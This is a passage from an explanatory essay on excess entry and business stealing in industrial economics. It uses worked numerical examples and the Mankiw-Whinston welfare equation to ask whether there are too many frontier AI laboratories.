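# Excess entry and business stealing among frontier AI laboratories

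## Fixed costs, free entry and the frontier AI laboratories

In industrial economics, excess entry means that a market has more firms than would be best for buyers and sellers taken together, even though every firm joined freely and covers its costs. It can occur where a firm must spend heavily before its first sale and then wins some of its customers from rivals. Frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability, seem to fit this description. Several of them each spend billions of dollars to train broadly similar models. According to the research institute Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This raises the questions of whether there are too many of these companies and whether each additional one makes the technology more dangerous.

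### Three bakeries where two would do

In an imaginary town, all bread is alike. Each bakery has a fixed cost of $200 a day for its rent, oven and baker, however many loaves it sells, and a marginal cost of $1 for the flour and power to make one more loaf. At $7 a loaf nobody buys bread, and every cent off that price sells one more loaf a day. A lone baker earns most by charging $4 and selling 300 loaves a day. As more bakeries open, the price falls towards $1 but never reaches it, because each baker knows that baking more will lower the price of every loaf he sells. The table shows the results of these invented figures for one to four bakeries. Customers' gains are the most that buyers would have paid for their bread minus what they did pay.

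| Bakeries | Price of a loaf | Loaves sold by each | Daily profit of each | Customers' gains | Gains plus all profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | 300 | $700 | $450 | $1,150 |
| 2 | $3.00 | 200 | $200 | $800 | $1,200 |
| 3 | $2.50 | 150 | $25 | $1,012.50 | $1,087.50 |
| 4 | $2.20 | 120 | −$56 | $1,152 | $928 |

Under free entry, firms keep joining a market until one more could not expect to cover its fixed cost. The third baker can earn $25 a day, so he opens. A fourth would lose $56 and stays away. The town ends up with three bakeries, but the last column peaks at two, the socially optimal number. This is the number that maximises consumers' gains plus firms' profits, after fixed costs, when firms set their own prices and output. Economists call this benchmark the "second best" because they imagine a planner who controls how many firms open but not what they charge. A government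 that could order bread sold at $1 would do better still with a single bakery, since the town would then pay the $200 only once, though it would have to cover the baker's loss.

A third bakery can be profitable for its owner and still leave the town worse off, because many of its sales come from the two older bakeries. Economists call this business stealing. Of the 150 loaves the third bakery sells each day, 100 would have been sold by the older two, and only 50 are new to the market. Buyers value those 50 at $2.75 each on average, and they cost $1 each to make, so the town gains $87.50 from them. But it spends another $200 on rent, an oven and a baker, for a net loss of $112.50 a day, which is the drop between the second and third rows of the table. The third bakery also makes everyone's bread 50 cents cheaper. On the 400 loaves the town was already buying, however, that saving comes out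 of the older bakers' revenue, so it cancels when gains and profits are added up.

Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, proved a general version of this result without specifying exactly how the firms compete. The example satisfies the conditions of their result by construction. If the third baker sold rye in a town that had only white bread, he would add variety, but his takings would not reflect its full value, and the bias toward excess entry could shrink or reverse.

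### Neither losses nor a bubble

A market can have too many firms in this sense even when every firm is profitable, as all three bakeries are. Mankiw and Whinston define their free-entry outcome so that no firm in the market would have been better off staying out, and the excess still appears. Losses don't prove that a market has too many firms either, because a young company may lose money for years while it builds something that nobody else offers.

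Accounting losses are also a poor guide because they can include changes in the value of a company's own securities, as happened at Anthropic, the laboratory that makes the Claude models. On 26 October 2026 the company filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for a sale of shares to the American public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, on revenue of about $16.3 billion. Most of the loss arose because bonds convertible into the company's shares had gained in value. In his review of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put cash flow over the same six months at plus $3.9 billion. Neither figure bears on whether the market has one laboratory too many. Judging that would require knowing how much of the $16.3 billion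 would have gone to a rival had Anthropic not existed, and how much worse off its customers would have been.

A speculative bubble is a different problem from excess entry. In a bubble, investors pay more for shares or data centres than future earnings can justify. Khaleej Times described a global selloff in technology stocks as investors began to doubt that trillions of dollars spent on data centres and chips would bring returns quickly enough. Even if those doubts prove wrong and customers pay enough to reward every investor, there could still be too many laboratories, each having paid for much the same research. If the doubts are right and share prices collapse, the number of laboratories might still have been about right, with only the price of owning them too high. A bubble can add to excess entry, since overconfident investors will finance entrants that a realistic forecast would have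 kept out. Those entrants come on top of the excess entry in the theory, which arises even when every forecast is correct.

### What a frontier laboratory does

Researchers at a frontier laboratory first look for better ways to design and train models. They test their ideas in experiments, many of which are smaller training runs. Some of these experiments, which the industry calls "derisking runs", prepare for the final training run, a much larger computation that produces the model the company releases. The laboratory then sells use of the model for a monthly subscription or for a fee on each request that another company's software sends to it.

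Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at increasing scale, synthetic training data and basic research. Epoch AI made these estimates by combining press reports on OpenAI's total computing bill with its own calculation of what each released model cost to train. It has since found a similar pattern at other laboratories.

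The experiments and the final training run are fixed costs, because they cost the same whether a thousand people use the finished model or a hundred million. The marginal cost is the cost of the computing needed to answer one more request. A laboratory's total computing budget includes both, since the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 therefore overstates its fixed computing cost by the amount spent on serving users. It also leaves out researchers' pay, which is mostly fixed.

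The comparison with a bakery fails in a few places, which limits how far the theory applies. An oven lasts for years, but a model becomes outdated quickly. Epoch AI has pointed out that frontier models keep only a small lead over models that anyone can run on a personal computer, and new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. A company can hardly hold its market position without paying for a new model, so its fixed cost is more like rent than the price of an oven.

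Some of the money is also recoverable. Mankiw and Whinston treat the cost of entry as sunk, meaning that a firm cannot get it back. Yet Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops AI models, now rents out part of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. If a laboratory closes, someone else can use its chips, but the resources it used on failed experiments and its researchers' time cannot be recovered. These would be the most lasting waste from a surplus laboratory.

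The potential entrants in Mankiw and Whinston's model are identical and face the same set-up cost, but among AI companies the pioneer probably pays more than the follower. Epoch AI argues that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Cheap imitation lowers the cost to society of an additional laboratory, but it also makes entry easier.

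Free entry means that any firm may enter an industry, and only the prospect of failing to cover the cost keeps firms out, however large that cost is. The term can therefore apply to frontier AI, where a newcomer needs billions.

### Where the idea came from

Economists have usually presumed that free entry is good for efficiency, and the first doubts pointed in the opposite direction from the bakery example. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that free entry can bring in too few firms when they sell differentiated products. In another article that year, he drew attention to how firms respond to one another's entry, which Mankiw and Whinston later credited as an early hint of their own argument. In *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry*, von Weizsäcker (1980) challenged the common view that governments should remove protections for existing firms against newcomers. He modeled economies of scale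 and the goodwill that established sellers enjoy, and in each case found plausible values for which more protection of incumbents would raise welfare.

Mankiw and Whinston identified the common cause of excess entry in 1986. Too many firms enter when a newcomer makes existing firms sell less and prices exceed marginal cost, because each lost sale was worth more to society than it cost to make. Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, then found that more firms enter than a government limiting their number would choose, whether or not it could also force prices down to marginal cost. This result became known as the "excess-entry theorem". *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (2014) extends it to industries with limited economies of scale in production. The same article also contains the opposite result, that too few firms enter when a newcomer increases its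 rivals' business.

In *An Interview with Kotaro Suzumura* (Bossert and Fleurbaey, 2014), Suzumura recalled that in the early 1980s Japanese officials and business leaders habitually complained of "excessive competition", while younger economists trained in Western theory considered competition the efficient way to allocate resources. The two groups barely spoke to each other. His theorem seemed to support the officials, but he said its purpose was instead to cast doubt on judging a market only by adding up gains and profits. That sum ignores both whether market participants are treated equally and what the economist Friedrich Hayek called competition as a discovery procedure, the process by which rivals find out which products and methods work. Leaving out discovery matters more in AI research than in baking. If nobody knows beforehand which approach to training will succeed, several laboratories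 may be worth more than the sum indicates, provided that they try different approaches.

### Wasted capital and added danger

People who worry that there are too many AI laboratories may mean either of two things. One is that an additional laboratory costs more in research and training than it adds in value, because much of its revenue would otherwise have gone to a rival. The other is that an additional laboratory raises the hazard, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophic failure, given that none has yet happened.

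The usual reason offered for the second claim is competitive pressure, and Anthropic's prospectus contains a version of it. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it will slow its research only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. This is one critic's reading of a text that lawyers write to sell shares and limit liability. It is evidence of how a laboratory describes its incentives to investors, but not of how much the rivalry adds to the hazard or whether a sixth competitor would matter to a company that already has five.

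Neither claim implies the other. A third bakery wastes money but endangers nobody. Conversely, a laboratory might serve only customers whom no other company reaches, perhaps because it works in languages that the others neglect. In Mankiw and Whinston's model, entry that leaves the sales of existing firms unchanged is efficient, so this laboratory's entry would not be excessive. The laboratory might still skimp on testing or release a model that someone uses to cause a disaster. The victims would include people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, and the sum of consumers' gains and profits leaves out their losses.

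The two concerns can even require opposite remedies. Merging two laboratories would save the cost of a duplicate research programme, but it would also combine their budgets and researchers in a single effort, which might reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Whether it did would depend on how much the two had been slowing each other down by dividing scarce chips and staff, and how much competition had been speeding them up.

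## Why free entry brings in too many firms

The bakery example used one invented demand curve and one way of competing. To get a general result, Mankiw and Whinston asked which features of a market cause the surplus firm. They needed to know only how output and price change when one more firm enters. From this they derived an equation that separates what the new firm earns from what existing firms lose when it enters.

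### Two stages and three assumptions

The model has two stages. In the entry stage, a very large number of identical firms each decide whether to pay an unrecoverable set-up cost K. In the production stage, the N firms that paid it sell the same product to the same customers. They may choose quantities, undercut one another or collude. The proof requires only that each firm produces the same amount q(N) and earns the same profit π(N).

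A firm spends c(q) to produce q units, not counting K, and its marginal cost is c′. Mankiw and Whinston assume that marginal cost stays level or rises as a firm produces more. The price P falls as total output, Q = N × q(N), grows.

Let N_free be the number of firms under free entry, and N_opt the number that a planner who controls only entry would choose to maximize welfare. Welfare is the sum of consumers' gains and all profits.

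How these two numbers compare depends on three assumptions about the production stage. First, total output rises with the number of firms, up to some finite limit. Second, each firm produces less as more firms enter, which is the business-stealing assumption. Third, the price never falls below marginal cost, however many firms enter. The first two assumptions mean that a newcomer takes some of its sales from rivals and adds some new ones, as the third bakery did.

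Polo (2016), in *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria*, works out when all three assumptions hold under Cournot competition, in which firms compete by choosing quantities. Roughly, the demand curve must not be too sharply bowed, and marginal cost, if it falls at all as output grows, must fall more slowly than price. When firms are few, price is normally above marginal cost, for the same reason as in the bakery town.

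### What one more firm adds to welfare

Welfare with N firms is the value that buyers place on everything produced, minus production costs and set-up costs:

W(N) = ∫₀^Q P(s) ds − N·c(q) − N·K

The integral adds up what buyers would be willing to pay for each successive unit. Their actual payments cancel out, as they did in the bakery example.

Now let N rise slightly, treating it for the moment as a number that can take any value. The newcomer produces q, and each existing firm changes its output by q′, which is negative. Total output therefore changes by q + N·q′, and buyers value each of these units at P. On the cost side, the newcomer spends c(q) + K, while the existing firms save their marginal cost on every unit they no longer make. This gives

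W′(N) = P·(q + N·q′) − c(q) − K − N·c′·q′

The newcomer's profit, π(N), is P·q − c(q) − K. Collecting those terms leaves

W′(N) = π(N) + N·(P − c′)·q′(N)

The newcomer considers only its profit π(N) when deciding whether to enter. The remaining term measures business stealing. Here q′ is the change in each existing firm's output, which is negative, and multiplying it by N gives the total change across these firms. Society loses P − c′ on each lost unit, because a buyer valued it at P and a firm could have made it for c′. The term is therefore negative when price is above marginal cost.

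Under free entry, firms enter until profit is zero. Only the business-stealing term is then left, so W′ is negative and slightly fewer firms would be better. This doesn't quite prove that the best number is lower, since welfare might have a higher peak at a larger N. Mankiw and Whinston avoided this problem by starting from the optimum. At N_opt, W′ is zero, so π(N_opt) must be positive to offset the business-stealing term. Profit per firm falls as N grows, because each firm sells less at a lower price. Firms will therefore keep entering past N_opt until profit is zero.

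The equation also implies that free entry brings in the right number of firms in two cases. If a newcomer leaves its rivals' output unchanged, q′ is zero and the private and social gains from entry are the same. They are also the same if firms sell at marginal cost, even if the newcomer takes most of its customers from rivals, because a lost unit was worth no more to its buyer than it cost to make. The second case requires marginal cost to rise with output, because a firm that sells at a constant marginal cost has nothing left over to pay K.

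### A market with room for seven firms and use for three

Suppose buyers will take Q million units when the price is 8 − Q dollars above a constant marginal cost, and entering costs $1 million. Each firm chooses its quantity, taking its rivals' output as given, and expands until the margin on one more unit no longer makes up for the lower price on the units it already sells. Since the price falls by a dollar for every extra million units, a firm stops when its sales in millions equal its margin in dollars. If N identical firms each sell q million units, then 8 − N·q = q, so each sells 8/(N + 1) million units at a margin of 8/(N + 1) dollars. Each firm's profit after the entry cost, in millions of dollars, is 64/(N + 1)² − 1.

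| Firms | Total sales (millions) | Sales of each (millions) | Price above marginal cost | Profit of each ($ millions) | Welfare ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | $4.00 | 15.00 | 23.00 |
| 2 | 5.33 | 2.67 | $2.67 | 6.11 | 26.44 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 2.00 | $2.00 | 3.00 | 27.00 |
| 4 | 6.40 | 1.60 | $1.60 | 1.56 | 26.72 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 1.33 | $1.33 | 0.78 | 26.11 |
| 6 | 6.86 | 1.14 | $1.14 | 0.31 | 25.35 |
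| 7 | 7.00 | 1.00 | $1.00 | 0.00 | 24.50 |
| 8 | 7.11 | 0.89 | $0.89 | −0.21 | 23.60 |

Seven firms enter and exactly break even, but welfare is highest with three. The equation for W′ explains both numbers. With three firms in the market, a marginal newcomer would earn $3 million, but its rivals would together cut output by 1.5 million units, each of which gave society a net gain of $2. That $3 million loss cancels the newcomer's profit. With seven firms, the newcomer earns nothing, and its rivals' lost output costs society $0.875 million.

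In *Review of Competition, Commitment, and Welfare by Kotaro Suzumura*, Rasmusen (1996) described the trade-off as between a lower price, whose benefit is "second-order" (small enough to neglect when the change is small), and a new fixed cost, which is first-order. This description fits the seventh firm, which adds only about 0.14 million units to the market for its $1 million set-up cost. It fits the second firm badly, because a monopolist holds back so much output that the second firm's entry raises welfare by $3.4 million even after its set-up cost.

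The same example yields a general formula. A firm's earnings before K shrink with the square of N + 1, because its sales and its margin both shrink in proportion. But only a fraction 1/(N + 1) of a marginal newcomer's sales are new to the market, so the social gain shrinks with the cube. Here free entry stops where (N + 1)² equals 64, and the optimum is where (N + 1)³ equals 64. For any straight-line demand curve and constant marginal cost, the two numbers satisfy

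(N_free + 1)² = (N_opt + 1)³

When the optimum is five firms, free entry brings in thirteen, and when the optimum is eight, it brings in twenty-six. The loss from excess entry falls here as the number of surplus firms rises. Mankiw and Whinston measured the loss as a share of the whole area between the demand curve and marginal cost, which is $32 million in the example. The loss is 7.8% of that area when seven firms enter instead of three, 5.2% when thirteen enter instead of five, and 3.8% when twenty-six enter instead of eight.

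More firms enter this market when the fixed cost K is small relative to demand. Mankiw and Whinston proved more generally that the welfare loss from excess entry vanishes as K approaches zero, provided that price approaches marginal cost as the number of firms grows. Excess entry is therefore a problem for industries with high fixed costs. Polo adds that, with constant marginal cost, the number of entrants depends on the ratio of the fixed cost to the size of the market. If demand and K both double, the same number of firms enter, so growth in sales does not remove the problem when K grows as fast.

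Welfare is higher with seven firms under free entry, at $24.5 million, than with one protected, unregulated firm, at $23 million. Under free entry the whole $24.5 million goes to buyers, whereas the monopolist keeps $15 million and leaves them $8 million. Buyers would also prefer seven firms to the optimal three, under which they get $18 million and the firms share $9 million. Three firms are optimal for a planner who counts a dollar of profit the same as a dollar of gains to buyers.

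Free entry does not always do better than a monopoly, though. In the bakery town it did slightly worse, with $1,087.50 a day from three bakeries against $1,150 from one. With straight-line demand, constant marginal cost and firms that choose quantities, free entry never does worse than a single firm if it brings in five or more firms. If it brings in two, three or four, it can do better or worse. An industry with only a handful of firms is in or near that range.

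A planner who could also set the price at marginal cost would need only one firm. Buyers would take 8 million units and gain $32 million, the firm would lose its $1 million set-up cost, and welfare would be $31 million, which is $6.5 million more than under free entry. Six surplus set-up costs account for $6 million of the difference, and the remaining $0.5 million is the value of sales lost because seven firms price above marginal cost. A limit of three firms saves four of the six surplus set-up costs but doubles the margin, so the value of lost sales rises to $2 million. For a planner who can control only entry, Mankiw and Whinston suggest a tax such as a licence fee. In the example, a fee of $3 million would let exactly three firms break even, and the revenue would not be a loss to society because the government could spend it.

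### How the firms behave after they enter

The proof does not depend on Cournot competition, but the size and even the direction of the error depend heavily on how firms behave after entry. Mankiw and Whinston illustrate this with a cartel and a price war. The table applies both to the same demand curve and $1 million set-up cost.

| Behaviour after entry | Firms under free entry | Welfare ($ millions) | Best number of firms | Welfare ($ millions) |
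|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose quantities | 7 | 24.5 | 3 | 27 |
| Firms act as a cartel | 16 | 8 | 1 | 23 |
| Two or more firms fight a price war | 1 | 23 | 2 | 30 |

The cartel always sells what a monopolist would, 4 million units at $4 above marginal cost, and its members share $16 million before set-up costs. Up to sixteen firms can join and still cover their set-up costs. Together they produce no more than one firm would, so fifteen of the set-up payments add no output. Mankiw and Whinston compare this to contests for a monopoly, in which rivals can spend as much on winning as the monopoly is worth.

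A cartel of sixteen would also be hard to hold together. If the members set prices and each can win the whole market for one period by cheating, Polo's condition for a stable cartel of n firms is that each values a dollar of next period's profit at no less than (n − 1)/n of a dollar this period, or about 94 cents for sixteen firms. The cartel figures are best taken as the extreme case of firms avoiding price competition.

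The price war leads to too few firms instead of too many. If two firms with identical products entered, they would undercut each other until the price equaled marginal cost, and neither would recover its $1 million entry cost. The second firm foresees this and stays out, so buyers face a monopolist, even though a second firm would be worth $7 million to society.

Polo finds the same pattern across a wide range of models, with the market supporting more firms when competition is softer. Firms in a crowded industry may have found ways to avoid competing on price, while an industry with one survivor may be fiercely competitive. The number of firms is therefore little help in judging whether there are too many unless one also knows how the price responds when another enters. Rasmusen made a related objection to Suzumura's work, that assuming Cournot competition settles in advance the crucial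 question of how far the price falls as firms enter.

### When firms come only in whole numbers

A country cannot have 2.4 steel firms. Once N must be a whole number, the strict result no longer holds, and free entry can bring in too few firms even with business stealing. Mankiw and Whinston proved that the shortfall is never more than one firm:

N_free ≥ N_opt − 1

The example would have a shortfall of firms if the set-up cost were $20 million instead of $1 million. A monopolist would earn $16 million from its sales and lose $4 million overall, so nobody would enter. But buyers would have gained $8 million from the monopolist's product. Society forgoes the net gain of $4 million because the firm cannot collect everything its product is worth to buyers.

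Constant marginal cost makes it easiest to see why free entry falls at most one firm short of the optimum. Consider the firm that brings the industry from N_opt − 1 firms to N_opt. Its contribution to society is the margin on the units it adds to the market, which must be at least K for the planner to want it. It adds no more units than it sells, and because of business stealing, it sells no more than each firm sold before it entered. The price was also higher then, so each of the N_opt − 1 earlier firms must have been earning at least K from its own sales. Free entry therefore brings in at least N_opt − 1 firms. Mankiw and Whinston's full proof also covers rising marginal cost.

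Being one firm short can be a serious error. In the price war, as K shrinks, the loss from one missing firm approaches a quarter of everything the market could yield. Mankiw and Whinston also cite simulations by the economist Martin Perry in which the whole-number problem is important only when free entry leads to one or two firms. If firms choose quantities, demand is a straight line and marginal cost is constant, entry can fall short only when no firm enters at all, as with the $20 million set-up cost.

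### Wider versions of the theorem

The optimum of three firms assumes that the planner cannot control the firms' prices. Suzumura and Kiyono show that free entry still brings in too many firms when compared with the first best, in which the government also enforces marginal-cost pricing.

With constant marginal cost this comparison is trivial, because one firm can serve everyone and a second only adds another K. If marginal cost rises with output, spreading production over several firms saves money. Suppose that in the same market each firm's marginal cost starts at zero and rises by a dollar with every million units it makes, and that buyers will take Q million units at a price of 8 − Q dollars. Seven firms still enter, but the best number is now five, whether the planner controls only entry or also sets the price at marginal cost. Welfare is $20.7 million under free entry, $21.1 million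 with five firms choosing their own output, and $21.7 million with five firms pricing at marginal cost. Rising marginal cost makes the excess smaller than in the earlier example and the welfare loss from it much smaller.

Frontier AI seems more likely to have falling costs than rising ones, so it matters whether the theorem still holds when marginal cost declines. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* extends it to mild declines. As *Free entry in a Cournot market with overlapping ownership* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) states the extension, free entry brings in at most one firm too few if entry takes business from rivals and marginal cost falls more slowly with a firm's output than price falls with total output. In the seven-firm market, this condition allows marginal cost to fall by anything less than a dollar for each extra million units a firm produces.

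When costs decline more steeply than that, Vives and Vravosinos find that the best number of firms is one, and that free entry brings in at least as many as it should. A large fixed cost K does not by itself put an industry in this category, since K is separate from the cost of making one more unit.

According to *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, free entry brings in more firms than the first best whether or not newcomers take business from existing firms. When newcomers increase their rivals' output, entry can therefore be too low for a planner who must accept the firms' own prices and too high for one who can set them. The article also contains an example in which free entry brings in the same number of firms as a planner who controls only entry would choose. In the market where firms choose quantities, this happens whenever K is between about $7.1 million and $16 million, because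 one firm then enters and one is best.

Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura (1993) show in *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare* that excess entry persists when firms commit money to cost-reducing research between entry and production. Allowing products to differ matters more, because the value of added variety can outweigh business stealing. Vives and Vravosinos show that overlapping ownership, where investors hold shares in several rivals, can also reverse the bias and lead to too few firms.

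Most of these models assume that firms are identical or that chance decides which ones enter. Rasmusen considered this a weakness. When Suzumura let firms differ in cost, he assumed that an entrant was equally likely to be efficient or inefficient, whereas real markets tend to admit firms with lower costs. If the seventh firm to arrive has the lowest costs, keeping it out protects less efficient firms. The value of limiting the number of firms therefore depends on how the firms that stay are chosen.

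The same bias can keep surplus firms in a market after demand has fallen. *Free Exit And Social Inefficiency* extends the model to a market where demand may turn out high or low and firms can recover part of their fixed cost by closing. When demand is low, too few firms leave, because each firm ignores the sales its exit would give its rivals. Suppose that in the seven-firm market, the most anyone would pay above marginal cost drops from $8 to $4, and a firm can recover $0.25 million of its set-up cost by closing. Each of the seven earns exactly $0.25 million by staying, so none gains by leaving. Welfare, including the recovered money, would be $8.5 million with three firms, against $7.9 million with seven.

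## What weakens the result, and what studies of three industries found

In the previous section's main example, seven firms enter a market where three would be best. That conclusion comes from comparing a newcomer's profit with the sales its rivals lose, and it leaves out any value the newcomer creates but cannot charge for. If that value is large enough, all seven firms are worth having.

### How large the missing benefit has to be

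With seven firms in the market, a marginal newcomer just recovers its $1 million set-up cost, while its rivals' lost output costs society $0.875 million. Suppose each firm also creates $0.875 million of benefits that nobody pays it for. No firm's profit changes, so seven firms still enter, but seven is now also the best number for society. If each firm's unpaid benefit were half the set-up cost, the best number would rise only from three to four.

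The 0.875 is the share of the newcomer's sales that come from its rivals. The newcomer sells 1 million units, and its rivals together sell 0.875 million fewer. Its total margin just covers its set-up cost, so its margin on the sales taken from rivals equals 0.875 of that cost. The same reasoning applies to any market with identical products, constant marginal cost and zero profits. If half of a newcomer's sales come from rivals, free entry produces the socially best number of firms when each firm brings an unpriced benefit worth half its set-up cost. With straight-line demand and firms that choose quantities, the share of sales taken from rivals under free entry is N/(N + 1) for N firms, which is 0.83 for five firms and 0.67 for two.

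### Variety

Buyers usually all pay the same price for a product, so those who like it best get it for less than it is worth to them. A newcomer with a different product therefore creates gains that it does not collect. Spence in 1976, and the economists Avinash Dixit and Joseph Stiglitz in 1977, found that free entry can bring in too few firms as a result.

Mankiw and Whinston put this effect and business stealing into one equation. They write buyers' total benefit as G[f(q₁) + f(q₂) + …]. The function f turns the quantity of each product into a contribution to buyers' satisfaction, and G puts a dollar value on the total. If f flattens as q grows, buyers get more from ten units each of two products than from twenty units of one. Welfare then changes with entry as follows:

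W′(N) = π(N) + N·(P − c′)·q′(N) + G′·[f(q) − q·f′(q)]

The term in square brackets is new. A newcomer adds G′·f(q) to buyers' benefit, but its revenue is only G′·f′(q)·q, because it sells every unit at the price of the last one. If products are identical, f is a straight line and the two amounts are equal.

Spence studied the case f(q) = q^β, with β between 0 and 1, in which a firm's revenue is always the fraction β of the value it adds. If β is 0.8 and marginal cost is constant, a newcomer with $1 million of revenue adds $1.25 million of value, and buyers keep the other $0.25 million. Spence also assumed that each firm ignores its own small effect on G′, which leads it to charge 25% more than marginal cost when β is 0.8. Of every dollar that rivals lose in sales, 20 cents is margin and 80 cents is cost that they no longer pay. Their lost sales always stay below $1.25 million, so business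 stealing costs society less than $0.25 million. That loss is smaller than the buyers' gain, so too few firms enter.

This result depends on how firms behave and on the shape of f. Mankiw and Whinston report that Roger Koenker and Martin Perry kept Spence's f but let each firm expect its rivals to react to its output. Free entry then brought in too many firms for some parameter values. Mankiw and Whinston found another functional form for which business stealing always outweighs variety, even under Spence's assumption about behaviour. Entry is excessive when the margin that rivals lose on the stolen sales exceeds the gains that buyers keep from the new product. A product that closely resembles an existing one adds little variety but may still take many customers.

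### Gains to suppliers

Entry can also raise the profits of the industry's suppliers. A newcomer ignores this gain when it decides whether to enter, just as it ignores its rivals' losses. *Free entry and social efficiency under vertical oligopoly* (Ghosh and Morita, 2007) uses this mechanism to challenge the excess-entry theorem. *Free Entry with Upstream Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hu, Masuyama and Mizuno, 2026) analyses a simple version in which a single supplier sells the firms one unit of input for each unit they produce.

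Suppose the seven-firm market includes such a supplier, which charges $8 for an input that costs it nothing to make. Buyers will take Q million units at a price of 16 − Q dollars. The firms face the same margins as before, so seven still enter. The $8 price maximizes the supplier's profit however many firms there are. A marginal eighth firm would take 0.875 million units from its rivals and add only 0.125 million to total sales. The supplier earns $8 on each added unit, so its profit rises by $1 million, more than the $0.875 million loss from business stealing. Entry is now slightly too low instead of much too high, and the best number of firms is about 7.5 if N need not be a whole number. With straight-line demand, constant marginal cost and a supplier that sets its price freely, the supplier's gain from a marginal entrant always equals the entrant's fixed cost, so it always outweighs business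 stealing.

The gain shrinks when something holds the input price down. Hu and colleagues model a supplier that puts weight θ on consumers' gains and 1 − θ on its own profit. A higher θ lowers the input price, which attracts more firms and leaves the supplier less to gain from each one. With linear demand, entry becomes excessive once θ exceeds 2/(N + 2), where N is the number of firms that enter. That threshold is 22% for seven firms, and it is higher when demand bends sharply downward.

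Hu and colleagues apply their model to Japanese electricity, where several regional suppliers have committed to low prices and many retailers entered after the government fully opened the retail market in 2016. They suggest that opening the market could have brought in too many retailers. Their argument is theoretical, and whether too many entered would depend on how much weight the suppliers really give to consumers. A regulatory cap on the input price might have a similar effect, since it would also leave the supplier less to gain from entry.

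How firms bargain with their suppliers also affects whether too many enter. In another 2007 article, Ghosh and Morita found that too few firms always enter when suppliers have enough bargaining power. Mukherjee (2009), in *Excessive entry in a bilateral oligopoly*, traced that result to their assumption of "efficient bargaining", in which the two sides settle price and quantity together. If they bargain only over the price and the buyer then chooses the quantity, too many firms can enter even when suppliers hold all the bargaining power, as long as the cost of entry is not very high. In other studies that Hu and colleagues review, whether too many firms enter depends on returns to scale or on cost differences between competing firms.

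### Investors who own several rivals

A firm whose owners also hold shares in its competitors has a reason to care about the business it steals from them. Vives and Vravosinos model this by having each firm maximise its own profit plus a fraction λ of every rival's profit. The firms are independent when λ = 0 and act as if they had a single owner when λ = 1.

Overlapping ownership can increase entry as well as reduce it. A potential entrant counts part of its rivals' losses, which discourages it from entering. But firms that care about each other's profits also compete less, so each earns more after entry, which encourages newcomers. Vives and Vravosinos identify a third effect: overlapping ownership changes how much an entrant takes from its rivals, which can increase or reduce entry.

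In the seven-firm market with λ at one half, the opposing effects on entry almost cancel. The firms restrict their output, so seven of them sell 5.1 million units in total instead of 7 million. The seventh firm earns $2.12 million before its set-up cost, up from $1 million. Its entry reduces the profit of each of the other six by $0.37 million, and it counts half of their combined loss, or $1.10 million, against entering. After the set-up cost, the net benefit it sees in entering is $0.02 million, so it enters, and an eighth firm stays out. The number of firms is unchanged, but welfare falls from $24.5 million to $20.8 million. Two firms behaving in the same way would be best, so five are still surplus. At a λ of 0.9, only one firm enters, which is also the best number.

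Entry is generally too low only if marginal cost rises with output, so that spreading production over more firms saves money. In the previous section's example with rising marginal cost, seven firms enter under independent owners, where five would be best. Under a single common owner, two enter where three would be best. Vives and Vravosinos find more generally that entry is too low when average costs rise with output and overlapping ownership is extensive. When costs fall so steeply that one firm is best, extensive overlapping ownership can result in only one firm entering. They therefore expect shared ownership to do more good among companies that discover drugs, which have large research costs, than among makers of generic copies.

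If investors buy into several rivals only after the firms have entered, the prospect of softer competition encourages entry, because each founder still considers only his own profit when deciding whether to enter. Vives and Vravosinos cite research on venture-capital funds that back several pharmaceutical start-ups. These funds close lagging projects and steer the companies towards other work, which limits duplicate spending but also gives the successful start-ups market power. Shared investors could have both effects on AI laboratories.

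Vives and Vravosinos describe a model by Susumu Sato and Toshihiro Matsumura in which firms located around a circle compete on price and buyers purchase a fixed total amount. In this model, entry always falls as common ownership grows. Welfare rises at first, because common ownership removes surplus firms, and then falls as too few remain.

### Scarce inputs and newcomers who bring business

Part of a firm's fixed cost may be pay for people or equipment that the industry cannot easily get more of. Any pay above what they would earn elsewhere is what economists call "rent". Rent is a cost to the firm but not to society, because it only moves money from one party to another.

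Suppose each firm in the seven-firm market needs a specialist team that could earn $1 million elsewhere, and only three such teams exist. Three firms can enter, and each earns $4 million before paying its team. Competition for the teams raises their pay to $4 million. The firms break even, as they would under the $3 million licence fee in the previous section, but the teams receive the money instead of the government. With five teams, five firms enter and pay falls to about $1.78 million. Two of the firms are then surplus, because their teams would have produced more value elsewhere. Scarcity therefore limits the waste to what the surplus firms' inputs could have produced in other uses, which may be much less than the firms paid for them.

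Some newcomers increase their rivals' sales instead of reducing them. A second shoe shop may bring so many shoppers to a street that the first one sells more. The business-stealing term in the equation then becomes positive, which is why *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* finds too little entry in such markets. Research can have a similar effect if one firm's discoveries lower its rivals' costs, although a newcomer may also take customers from those rivals.

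### Radio stations

The cost of running a radio station hardly depends on how many people listen, so nearly all of it is fixed. Stations charge listeners nothing and sell their attention to advertisers. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel (1999) described their study of the industry as a first attempt to quantify the inefficiency of free entry.

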